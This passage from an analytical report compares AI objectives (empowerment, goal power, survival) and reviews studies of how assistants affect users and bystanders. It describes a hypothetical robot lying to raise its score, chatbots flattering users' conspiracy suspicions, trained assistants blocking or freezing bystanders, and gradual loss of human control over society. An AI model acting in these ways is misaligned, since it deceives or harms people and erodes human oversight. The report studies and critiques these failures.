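Heitzig and Potham question whether this is undesirable, because the robot would do it only when doing so increased aggregate human power. But Nadia and Omar might have agreed to install a real meter if they had known the truth. The score gives the robot no reason to prefer an honest arrangement unless the lie is likely to fail.

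They also suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot itself predicts. This would discourage lies and encourage the robot to share its predictions. However, the robot will still lie if it gains more from the lie than it loses to the penalty, for example if the lie is worth 2 bits and the penalty is 1.5. The penalty also doesn't cover lies about other matters, such as what the robot plans to do or whether the shed is locked. And because it compares people's beliefs with the robot's predictions, it would reward the robot for spreading its own mistakes.

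Plain empowerment provides even less protection, since it ignores beliefs altogether.

### Exploiting errors in the estimate

Even a system that never deceives anyone can go wrong, because it acts on an estimate of people's options. For example, if it looks only a short time ahead, it will count what a ruinous loan lets Nadia do this month but not the later repayments.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also favours plans that the robot has overestimated. Suppose a hundred plans would each leave Nadia with exactly 4 bits, and the robot's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 bits better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to almost 3.9 bits. A stronger optimiser can compare more plans, so it is more likely to pick one because of an error.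 Soft maximisation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A robot that learns from camera images has to learn which differences matter, and it may get this wrong. It might give more weight to Nadia's control over a panel of coloured lights than to her four destinations, just as the empowerment maximiser chose seven irrelevant switches.

Measures can also disagree when there are no irrelevant switches to exploit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ruled out such switches in their randomly generated worlds by making every outcome a possible goal. They then compared how empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same states, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement fell from 0.86 in worlds with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The lower agreement in the larger worlds is worrying, though all of these worlds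 are too small to show how far the measures would diverge in a real home.

Other errors could come from the robot's training. Heitzig and Potham warn about models that are convenient but inaccurate in their level of detail, the goals they list or how they represent human behaviour, and they compare the result to wishful thinking.

The robot's predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If it predicts that Nadia can't repair her bicycle, it may do every repair for her. She then never learns how, and the records appear to confirm the prediction. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual questions might help, such as what she would manage if the robot left the repairs to her.

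### How current assistants influence people

Evidence about today's chatbots shows how a system can influence people who remain free to ignore it. Developers don't train these chatbots to maximise anyone's empowerment, so the evidence can't show what a strong empowerment optimiser would do.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote messages from simulated users, and the researchers kept 500 for each of six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault. In the learning tests, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving away the answer.

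| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a preference for palindromes, that conflicts with a common one, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
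| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The results varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Newer models didn't reliably score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

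These scores depend on contested judgements. A model loses points if it agrees to be somebody's companion, although a person who wants an AI companion might call that rule paternalistic. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human score, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The tests consist of single replies to simulated users in English, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as a training target.

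*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors are at Anthropic. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

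Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

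The chatbot rarely invented falsehoods. More often, it enthusiastically agreed with users' suspicions, for example that relatives or government agencies were plotting against them. In other conversations, it judged users' partners or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories, and others sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

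A measure that counts outward options would miss most of this. Someone who sends the chatbot's message could have written her own, so her empowerment hasn't fallen. Her effective empowerment might be low if she always sends whatever it drafts, but it would be just as low for someone who sends the drafts because they say what she means. Goal power could reflect the harm from a false belief only if the system's model of her included the belief and marked it as false.

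Users' approval is also a poor safeguard. The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Approval was below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret.

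The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot changed or whether different people were using or rating it. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. To test whether these scores favour disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more replies made little difference to how often the selected reply was disempowering. This suggests that the preference model, though trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not strongly encourage or reliably discourage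 disempowerment on these prompts.

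## When help for one person takes options from others

The people in those conversations had chosen to use a chatbot, but assistants also affect people who never asked for their help. Suppose Nadia's robot clears the shed door by stacking the boxes in the hallway she shares with Omar. She can now reach her bicycle, so her score goes up, but Omar can't get his pram out of his flat. Omar is a *bystander*, a person affected by an assistant serving someone else.

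*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on language-model assistants, lists three ways an assistant can involve people who aren't using it. It can handle information about them, sense them in a shared space, or expose them to what it writes or does. Nadia involves Omar without his agreement if she asks an assistant to summarise their quarrel, leaves it listening while they have dinner, or has it email him.

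Most of the scores described so far would leave Omar out. Heitzig and Potham observe that the main proposals for maximising human empowerment lack a way to combine several people's influence. They intend their own inequality-averse total to fill that gap.

### Bystander disempowerment

To measure the harm to a bystander, we can add up their effective empowerment over time, giving later moments less weight. We do this once with the assistant being tested and once with an assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower with the assistant being tested, we call this *bystander disempowerment*.

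A random assistant is a convenient baseline because it favours nobody, but it still gets in people's way, for example by leaving boxes in doorways. A bystander could therefore count as unharmed under this definition and still be worse off than with no assistant.

A theorem gives a condition under which an assistant must disempower the bystander. Call an action a *trade-off* if it raises the user's empowerment by some minimum amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how many more trade-offs the assistant makes than a random one would, with later ones again counting for less. Let ε be the most that everything else it does could give back to the bystander. The bystander ends up worse off whenever

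η × δ > ε

For example, suppose Nadia's robot makes six more trade-offs than a random robot, and each takes at least half a bit from Omar. If the robot's other effects give him back at most 2 bits, he is at least 1 bit worse off overall.

The theorem is mostly arithmetic, since losses that exceed gains always leave a net loss. It doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-offs. But it has a useful special case for bottlenecks, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. If closing the bottleneck gives the user more influence and the bystander less, closing it is a trade-off. Before switching on an assistant, designers can look for bottlenecks that it controls.

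### Disempower-Grid

Disempower-Grid, from the same team as the theorem, is a set of small grid worlds that each contain a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal cell, and neither's reward depends on the other's.

In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner near a narrow hallway. An assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment pushed a box into a spot that kept the bystander from leaving the hallway, and never pulled it back. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way.

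Limiting what the assistant could do didn't solve the problem. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another layout, the assistant had no body, could move any box in the grid, and could freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, although its reward depended only on the user's empowerment.

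The researchers had designed these layouts by hand, so they also tested 400 computer-generated worlds, each a five-by-five grid. The assistants had four levels of ability. The least able had to walk up to a box to move it, while the most able could move boxes from anywhere and freeze the bystander. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment. Others stood in for assistants that infer the user's goal. These could observe her goal and maximised her chance of reaching it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander.

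| Assistant's ability | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 43% | 49% |
| Level 2 | 56% | 61% |
| Level 3 | 31% | 58% |
| Level 4 | 27% | 96% |

The large gap in the last row may arise because a user's empowerment depends on many cells, while her success depends on one. Opening up space for the user often opens it up for the bystander too, and an assistant that can move any box can do this without blocking anybody. An assistant that pursues a single goal needs only one clear path. If it can keep the bystander off that path by freezing him, its reward doesn't discourage it from doing so. The percentages alone can't confirm this explanation.

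The results count against single-user assistance in general, not only against empowerment. Both rewards leave out what the bystander loses, and at every level of ability, the assistant that pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander more often than the one that pursued the user's empowerment. Replacing empowerment with goal inference would therefore have made things worse in these worlds, even if the assistant never misread the goal.

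Empowerment can be the more harmful objective in other settings, particularly when people share something that only one person can use at a time. Suppose a tennis court has eight free slots on Saturday. An assistant helping Nadia play at six would book one slot, but an assistant designed to keep her options open would book all eight, which gives her 3 bits of choice until Saturday and leaves no slots for anyone else.

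The percentages also depend on how the researchers generated the worlds. Their program puts boxes around the user and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path to his goal, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. This is a good test of whether the problem can occur, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would occur in a real home.

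The simulated people also don't behave much like real ones. They follow fixed rules for finding a path, so the bystander can't complain, ask the user to stop her assistant, or negotiate with her. The researchers also measured empowerment only three steps ahead. They estimated how much a person's next move affects where that person will be after three steps, assuming that everyone moves at random after the first. Three steps cover much of a five-by-five grid, but in a house, the estimate wouldn't reflect a locked door at the end of the corridor.

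### Counting the bystander as well

An obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tested it in 110 versions of the hallway layout, which differed in the positions of the goal and of the key needed to enter it. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and prevented the assistant from blocking the way with the box.

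Joint empowerment worked well for the bystander, though the researchers had expected it to fail. His empowerment rose during training in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. He earned more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user earned significantly less.

When two people share a hallway, an assistant that respects both of them will sometimes be less useful to one, which isn't necessarily a fault. But the user buys the assistant, so a company that sells assistants has a commercial reason to ignore the bystander's interests.

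Adding the two scores also gives the bystander only limited protection. If stacking boxes in the hallway raised Nadia's score by 2 bits and lowered Omar's by 1.5, the sum would rise by half a bit, so the robot would stack them. An inequality-averse total would give Omar's loss more weight if he started with less power than Nadia.

Designers could instead adapt the rules against destroying options. The robot could help Nadia in any way it liked, provided that Omar kept at least the options he would have had if it had done nothing. In the hallway layout, this rule would restrict Nadia very little, because the robot could free her by stepping aside. But if the robot could free her only by blocking Omar, the rule would leave her trapped. Somebody would have to decide whether that was fair, and the answer might depend on what each of them needed to do.

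All these remedies require the assistant to model what each bystander can do. Nadia's robot might be able to do this for Omar, but in a railway station it would have to model hundreds of strangers, and its estimates for most of them would be poor.

### Gradual disempowerment

A survival objective would count no loss in any of these worlds, as with Nadia's blocked shed, because the bystander is still alive. It could also fail to count a loss of influence across a whole society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from *permanent human disempowerment*, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, though people may still be alive and even prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not by itself count as permanent disempowerment, because people may be able to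 take those decisions back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. People influence economies, states and cultures partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and it has to limit what it demands of its soldiers because they might refuse orders. The paper compares a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

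In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The economic part of the argument is that if AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. A firm that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that didn't, so even managers who disliked handing decisions to AI would feel pressure to do it.

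Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now, but they control a shrinking share of resources and have little say in how society develops. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could eventually lead to extinction. A survival objective would give an AI system a reason to prevent absolute disempowerment only if the system looked far enough ahead to predict the deaths. It would give the system no reason to prevent relative disempowerment that went no further.

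All of this could happen while each AI system does what its operator asked. Suppose, for example, that a thousand people each have an assistant that gives its user 1 bit of empowerment and takes 0.002 bits from each of the other 999. Everyone gains 1 bit from her own assistant and loses about 2 bits to other people's. Yet nobody would benefit from giving up her assistant alone, because she would lose the 1 bit and still bear the other losses. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is broader, since an AI system that runs a company or a ministry need not empower any particular person.

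*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes this more permanent, structural problem from the distorted beliefs and judgements of individual chatbot users, but suggests the two could be connected. If people working with AI produced work that didn't reflect human values and outcompeted people working without AI, more of the economy and culture would move away from those values.

Checks in one part of society may not help much, because each part can influence the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby governments to permit it. If a government responded by taxing those companies and paying everyone an income, people could buy what they need, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

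A target that adds up individual empowerment would count absolute disempowerment as a loss, because people who can't afford food or travel have fewer options. It could easily miss relative disempowerment, such as losing the vote. Suppose one person votes in a two-candidate election with a million voters, and each of the others is equally likely to choose either candidate. Her vote changes her candidate's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, which gives her less than a millionth of a bit of empowerment over the result. Abolishing the election would therefore reduce the voters' total empowerment by only about half a bit. An assistant could offset that loss by giving a single person a slightly wider choice of holidays. Goal power has the same problem, since a voter's preferred candidate has roughly a 50% chance of winning whether or not she can vote.

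Designers would have to measure what people can do together as well as what each can do alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand them. They see these measurements as one part of a response and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

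Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold this way. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and that they assume society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, sometimes before a technology has arrived. He expects major social conflict that could redirect or even reverse the process.

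This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But resistance depends partly on the kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a protest is harder to ignore when the police might refuse to break it up. Jedlička's objection is strongest if people resist while the economy and the state still need them, and much weaker if relative disempowerment is comfortable enough that most people don't object until later.

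## Welfare that neither survival nor options measures

People may not object to losing power if their lives are comfortable, and they can also keep all their power and still be miserable. A commenter on *Worldwork for Ethics* raised the second problem about its Going-on principle, which would keep conscious beings alive and able to make decisions. The commenter called the principle a start, but pointed out that it doesn't favour heaven over hell, because people stay alive and make decisions in both. The commenter then asked whether we shouldn't want a value system that ranks happiness above suffering.

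The objection applies to the more exact targets too. Suppose heaven has 16 pleasant rooms and hell has 16 painful ones. The residents of each place never die and can walk freely between their own rooms. A survival objective gives both places the highest possible score. Empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, in both. Goal power is also 4 bits in both if each room is a separate goal, because Heitzig and Potham require that the names of goals make no difference. By these measures, a system that had to send people to one place or the other might as well choose at random. *On infinite ethics* imagines God deciding whether to create an infinite heaven or an infinite hell, and firmly rejects flipping a coin.

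*Worldwork for Ethics* recommends happiness, but mainly because happy beings are better able to help others go on existing. The essay also treats any significant and sustained objection to continuing to exist as a contradiction that a system should stop, so a resident of hell who would rather not exist would apparently have to stay.

### Why protecting power might protect welfare

Defenders of an option target can reply that power and welfare rarely diverge so completely, because people who suffer use whatever options they have to escape. The residents of hell would walk to heaven if they could, so an assistant that gave them more options would let them leave. People escape much ordinary misery in the same way. Nadia turns on the heater when she is cold, and she can leave a job she hates if she has some savings.

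This reply works only if there is an escape that the person knows about and can manage. It doesn't help if both places have to stay closed, because an assistant that maximised options would then choose a hell with 17 rooms over a heaven with 16.

Suffering also reduces power directly. Illness keeps people in bed, fear keeps them indoors, and pain makes them choose badly. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, how well a person chooses can depend on the state she is in, so the robot has a reason to bring about states in which she chooses better. Suppose Nadia has five options and is about 20 (e³) times as likely to pick the one she wants as any one of the others. She then gets it 83% of the time. If pain lowers that ratio to about 2.7 (e), she gets it only 40% of the time, and her goal power falls by about 2 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to treat her pain, even without a rule about pain.

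Jacob Cannell's case for empowerment suggests an evolutionary reason to expect power and welfare to go together. He argues that curiosity, fun and the desire for status evolved because they led our ancestors to gain power. If so, whatever makes people more powerful should often make them happier too. But as one of his critics replies, people do things for fun long before they have any reason to think it will make them more powerful, and they want to have fun and not to suffer for its own sake. Evolution may explain why people have these wants, but that doesn't make them a means to something else. Pain that continues for years after an injury has healed no longer signals a threat to a person's power, but it hurts as much as before.

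An option target handles such pain badly. Suppose Nadia has a constant backache that nothing relieves, but she can still reach all four of her usual places and choose among them as well as ever. She has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as she would without the ache. If somebody developed a painkiller, and the robot's model recorded whether she was in pain, she could visit each place with or without the ache. That makes eight outcomes, or 3 bits. But if her healthy neighbour Omar also has four places to go, a pill that *causes* backache would likewise raise his empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

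Omar would leave his pill in the cupboard, so it wouldn't hurt him. But an assistant that could develop only one of the pills would have no reason to prefer the painkiller to Omar's. It would also prefer the painkiller to a permanent cure, because a cure would return Nadia to four outcomes, or 2 bits.

An assistant that protects people's power will probably relieve a lot of suffering, but only suffering that keeps them from doing something else.

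### Infants, people with dementia, and animals

The argument from power to welfare depends on a person being able to act on what she wants, and a newborn can do very little on purpose. An assistant that plans over a long horizon still has a reason to feed, protect and teach her, because she may have a great many options in thirty years. It has less reason to comfort her. Suppose she needs an operation, and a stronger anaesthetic would delay her recovery by a day. If the pain had no lasting effects, the delay would slightly reduce her power and the pain would not, so the assistant would choose the weaker anaesthetic.

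Suppose Nadia's grandmother has advanced dementia, and no treatment will restore her abilities. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of how she would pursue each possible goal, but she would behave in much the same way whatever the goal was. Suppose the list of goals includes "she is warm" and "she is cold". She attains the first in a warm room and the second in a cold room. The names of goals don't affect the score, so she scores the same in both rooms. People whose power is the same in two states don't affect which state ranks higher in the total for everybody, so she doesn't affect how the two rooms rank.

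A survival objective would do slightly better. It would give the assistant a reason to keep her alive, but not to keep her warm unless the cold threatened her life.

Heitzig and Potham leave open who counts as human, but the answer makes little difference for the grandmother, because the robot could count her as fully human and still have no reason to turn up the heating.

Animals raise a harder version of the problem because the formula for aggregate power covers only humans, so a hen's suffering doesn't affect it. More human power could even make hens worse off, because people with more options can keep more animals in bad conditions.

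If designers added hens to the sum on equal terms, the robot's strong preference for helping the least powerful would, at ξ = 1, lead it to cut two people from 10 bits to 3 each in order to raise one hen from 1 bit to 2. The hen's gain lowers the total shortfall by ¼, while each person's loss raises it by slightly less than ⅛. To avoid this, designers would have to give hens a lower weight, and information theory doesn't provide one. Even with a sensible weight, the score would measure how much a hen can do, but she mostly needs to be free of pain.

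### Binding promises

Some people can use their options well but live better after giving some up. Suppose a man promises to care for his disabled brother for the rest of their lives. The promise is worth so much to the brother because the man won't reconsider it every year. Similarly, protesters who chain themselves to a tree make it harder to cut down because they can't easily leave.

Heitzig and Potham's robot would help with such commitments, since it eventually obeys irreversible orders. But it would still have a reason to preserve a way out. It might keep a spare key to the protesters' chains, or save money so that the man could leave his brother. People often want an exit, and it can protect those who made a promise under pressure. But if being bound is good for someone, the robot would be working to undo what she values.

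### Whether more choice makes people happier

Experiments can partly answer how closely power and welfare are related for most adults. *Choice overload* is the idea that too many options can make people choose less willingly, or like their choice less. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* describes the best-known study, in which researchers set up two tasting tables in a Californian supermarket, one with 24 jams and the other with 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one, or about 2 and 12 buyers per 100 passers-by respectively. Those who bought from the smaller display were also more satisfied with their choice.

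This result does not hold generally. In a 2010 meta-analysis, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments on choice overload. The average effect was almost zero, at about 0.02 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between experiments. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that extra options are more likely to cause overload when they are hard to compare or when people don't know what they want.

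Having some choice instead of none seems to help. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* reports an experiment on mental health exercises. Participants who could choose from 4 or 16 exercises were more satisfied with their decision, and appeared more likely to practise an exercise, than participants who were offered only one. At work, the benefits may have a limit. *Managers’ Well-Being in the Digital Era* describes a theory in which control over one's job is good for health up to a point, beyond which further options become another demand. It cites a study in which people who felt they had too much freedom to decide wanted less of it.

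Empowerment does not level off in this way. Going from 4 options to 16 adds 2 bits, the same as going from 1 to 4. Goal power can fall as a menu grows, but only because people make more mistakes. If a shopper always finds the right jam after an exhausting half-hour, her goal power is reduced only by a small discount for the delay, not by her exhaustion.

Jam and exercises are also far removed from the freedom to choose a career or a partner, for which surveys of whole countries provide better evidence. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Ronald Inglehart, Roberto Foa, Christopher Peterson and Christian Welzel, 2008) used surveys from 1981 to 2007. Happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and the analysis suggests that a growing sense of free choice was a major reason. This supports the view that power and welfare usually go together, but it doesn't establish which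 causes the other, since happy people may simply feel freer. The surveys also measured how free people felt, which is closer to subjective empowerment than to the objective kind that most of these targets measure.

### Surviving and flourishing

A survival objective leaves out even more of welfare. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, that surviving and achieving a good future are separate problems. He models the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do.

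Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that survivors would on average achieve 10% of what the future could be worth. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%. Doubling the value of the survivors' future without reducing the risk would raise it to 16%. A system with a survival objective would pursue only the smaller of these two gains.

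The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone who thinks a world of free and happy people is already close to the best possible might use 90% instead. Removing the risk of extinction would then raise the expected value from 72% to 90%, while making the survivors' future perfect would raise it only to 80%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much better the best futures are than merely good ones.

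In 2022, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, was much more optimistic about the survivors' prospects. He expected that if people aligned a superintelligent AI with humanity's ideal preferences, the future would achieve at least 95% of its potential. If he is right, such alignment would solve both problems. But aligning an AI with ideal preferences is nearly the opposite of giving it a minimal goal, so his view doesn't support building a system that only keeps people alive.

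A better defence of survival is that people must be alive to improve a bad future. That is a good reason for people to make preventing extinction a high priority, but a weaker reason to give a machine a survival objective, because the machine might protect people by confining them, which would leave them unable to improve anything.

### Learned values now, empowerment later

Cannell's mixed proposal, in which an assistant learns people's short-term wants and uses empowerment only for the long term, would deal with some of the worst cases. An assistant that had learned people want relief from pain would treat Nadia's back whether or not the pain kept her at home. It could also keep her grandmother warm, if it learned from signs of distress as well as from choices. Pain is also easier to recognise than most wants. Nadia's grimace is better evidence of what she wants in the next minute than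 her daily trip to the office is of what she wants from life.

However, someone has to decide how long the short term lasts. Suppose the learned wants cover the next month, and a treatment would stop Nadia's backache for six weeks but then bring it back, much worse, for ten years. If the later pain didn't limit what she could do, neither part of the assistant's goal would count against the treatment. The assistant would notice the pain when it arrived and try to relieve it, but by then it might be too late.

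Another mixture is the version of Heitzig and Potham's robot that gradually gives more weight to a person's likelier goals. Designers could avoid a sudden cut-off by making the weights more equal as the robot looks further ahead. But the weights reflect how likely a person is to have a goal, not how much it matters to her. Almost everybody wants relief from both mild headaches and agony, so the two goals would get nearly the same weight.

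These changes remove most of the minimal target's simplicity. The designers need a method for inferring what people want, which they had hoped to avoid, as well as an estimate of empowerment and a way to weigh the two against each other. They do avoid having to predict what people will want in thirty years, which helps because distant wants are the hardest to learn. But under the long-term part of the goal, a future in which people enjoy their power counts the same as one in which they only accumulate more of it. The critic who defended fun as an end in itself also objects that the values that differ most from empowerment determine what kind of future we get.

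### Leaving welfare to people

Defenders of a minimal target can reply that it is meant to protect what people need to pursue welfare as they understand it, not to measure welfare. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham call the ability to pursue diverse goals "essential for wellbeing", which doesn't imply that it is all there is to wellbeing. They also note that philosophers have defended a duty to empower others by appeal to its consequences, moral duty, and virtuous character. People who disagree about what makes a life good might therefore still agree on this target.

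Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that avoiding harm isn't enough. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, when psychologists learned to diagnose illness but couldn't tell from this what a good life was. In their view, an AI system can likewise meet a growing list of safety requirements without getting better at helping people flourish, which they take to include health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships.

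Yet they too want people to define their own flourishing. A system that pursued a fixed idea of flourishing could push users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish imposing goals on people from giving guidance they have agreed to, such as when someone asks a system to hold her to her long-term aims. An assistant with a minimal goal could offer such guidance as one more option, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, at least for adults who know roughly what they want and can ask for it.

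The defence works better for a rule against destroying options than for an assistant that maximises them. If Nadia's robot may do anything that leaves her options intact, she can spend her evenings and her money as she likes. A robot that maximises her options will try to steer both towards whatever gives her the most options, so it hardly leaves her welfare up to her.

A robot can't leave welfare to someone who is unable to look after their own. People usually solve this problem by having someone else decide, as parents do for babies. If Nadia arranges her grandmother's care, a robot that protects Nadia's power to do so will indirectly protect her grandmother, and a human still makes the decision. But this works only for those who have a relative or guardian who cares about them, and many animals and some people don't.

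Designers could add a rule that the system must not cause severe suffering or leave it untreated. Heitzig and Potham are wary of lists of basic human needs, which are hard to compile and require the robot to interpret its observations. But their own robot may need a language model to supply its list of goals, and a model that can list what people want could probably include avoiding agony. A rule about severe suffering also needs far less agreement than a full account of welfare, since, as Laukkonen and colleagues observe, pain is more immediate and universal than living well. The target would then protect something people want for its own sake, freedom from agony, as well as a precondition for other things they want.

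## Six policies scored by each target

Suppose an AI has to choose one of six policies for how Nadia will live for the next year. The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and the arithmetic is original to this report.

In the *sealed shelter*, Nadia is almost certain to survive, but nothing she does affects what happens. In *ordinary life*, she can choose between 64 outcomes, such as a new job or a month at her sister's house. *Dangerous abundance* offers her 4,096 outcomes, but she has a 40% chance of dying before she reaches any of them. The *padded menu* also has 4,096 entries, but they are only the 64 ordinary outcomes, each in 64 colours of wrapping paper.

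The other two policies leave her with the 64 ordinary outcomes. Under *misery*, she is in constant pain whichever she picks. Under the *implanted belief*, the AI has convinced her that only one is acceptable, so she always picks it.

In the table, S is the chance that she survives the year and k is the number of outcomes she can choose between if she does. Empowerment is S × log₂ k. Goal power is log₂(k × S²), assuming ζ = 2, no discount for delay and a separate goal for each outcome. Effective empowerment is calculated as if she is equally likely to choose each of her outcomes, unless the AI has fixed her choice.

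| Policy | S | k | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed shelter | 0.9999 | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Ordinary life | 0.99 | 64 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.97 |
| Dangerous abundance | 0.60 | 4,096 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 10.53 |
| Padded menu | 0.99 | 4,096 | 11.88 | 11.88 | 11.97 |
| Misery | 0.99 | 64 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.97 |
| Implanted belief | 0.99 | 64 | 5.94 | 0 | 5.97 |

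An AI with a survival objective would choose the sealed shelter, because it cuts her risk of death to a hundredth of the ordinary level. An AI that maximised empowerment or goal power would choose the padded menu. If that weren't available, it would choose dangerous abundance over ordinary life.

Only effective empowerment scores the implanted belief differently from ordinary life. It is zero under the belief, but it would also be zero if she picked that outcome every year because she loved it. Goal power could fall too, depending on the belief. If the AI had convinced her that the other 63 outcomes were impossible, she wouldn't try to reach them even if she wanted to. Her goal power would be about zero if the model of her included this.

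### How much risk the power measures allow

An AI that maximised empowerment would prefer dangerous abundance to ordinary life until the risk of death passed about 50%, and one that maximised goal power would do so until the risk passed about 88%. Empowerment multiplies all 12 of her bits by 0.6, removing 4.8. Goal power multiplies the sum inside the logarithm by 0.6², which removes only 1.47 bits, however many she has.

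Designers could make goal power more cautious by raising ζ. Ordinary life scores higher than dangerous abundance once ζ is above about 8.3. But a robot with ζ that high would offer an error-prone person only two or three options, by the same formula that gave 19 when ζ was 2.

These results also depend on how the designers score death. Empowerment treats death as a single outcome, so its score is log₂ 1, which is 0. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) equates death with an empty set of options and leaves the empty set out of its measure. An AI couldn't set k to 0 when a person dies, because log₂ 0 is minus infinity. Every policy with any risk of death would then have an average score of minus infinity, and the AI couldn't rank those policies.

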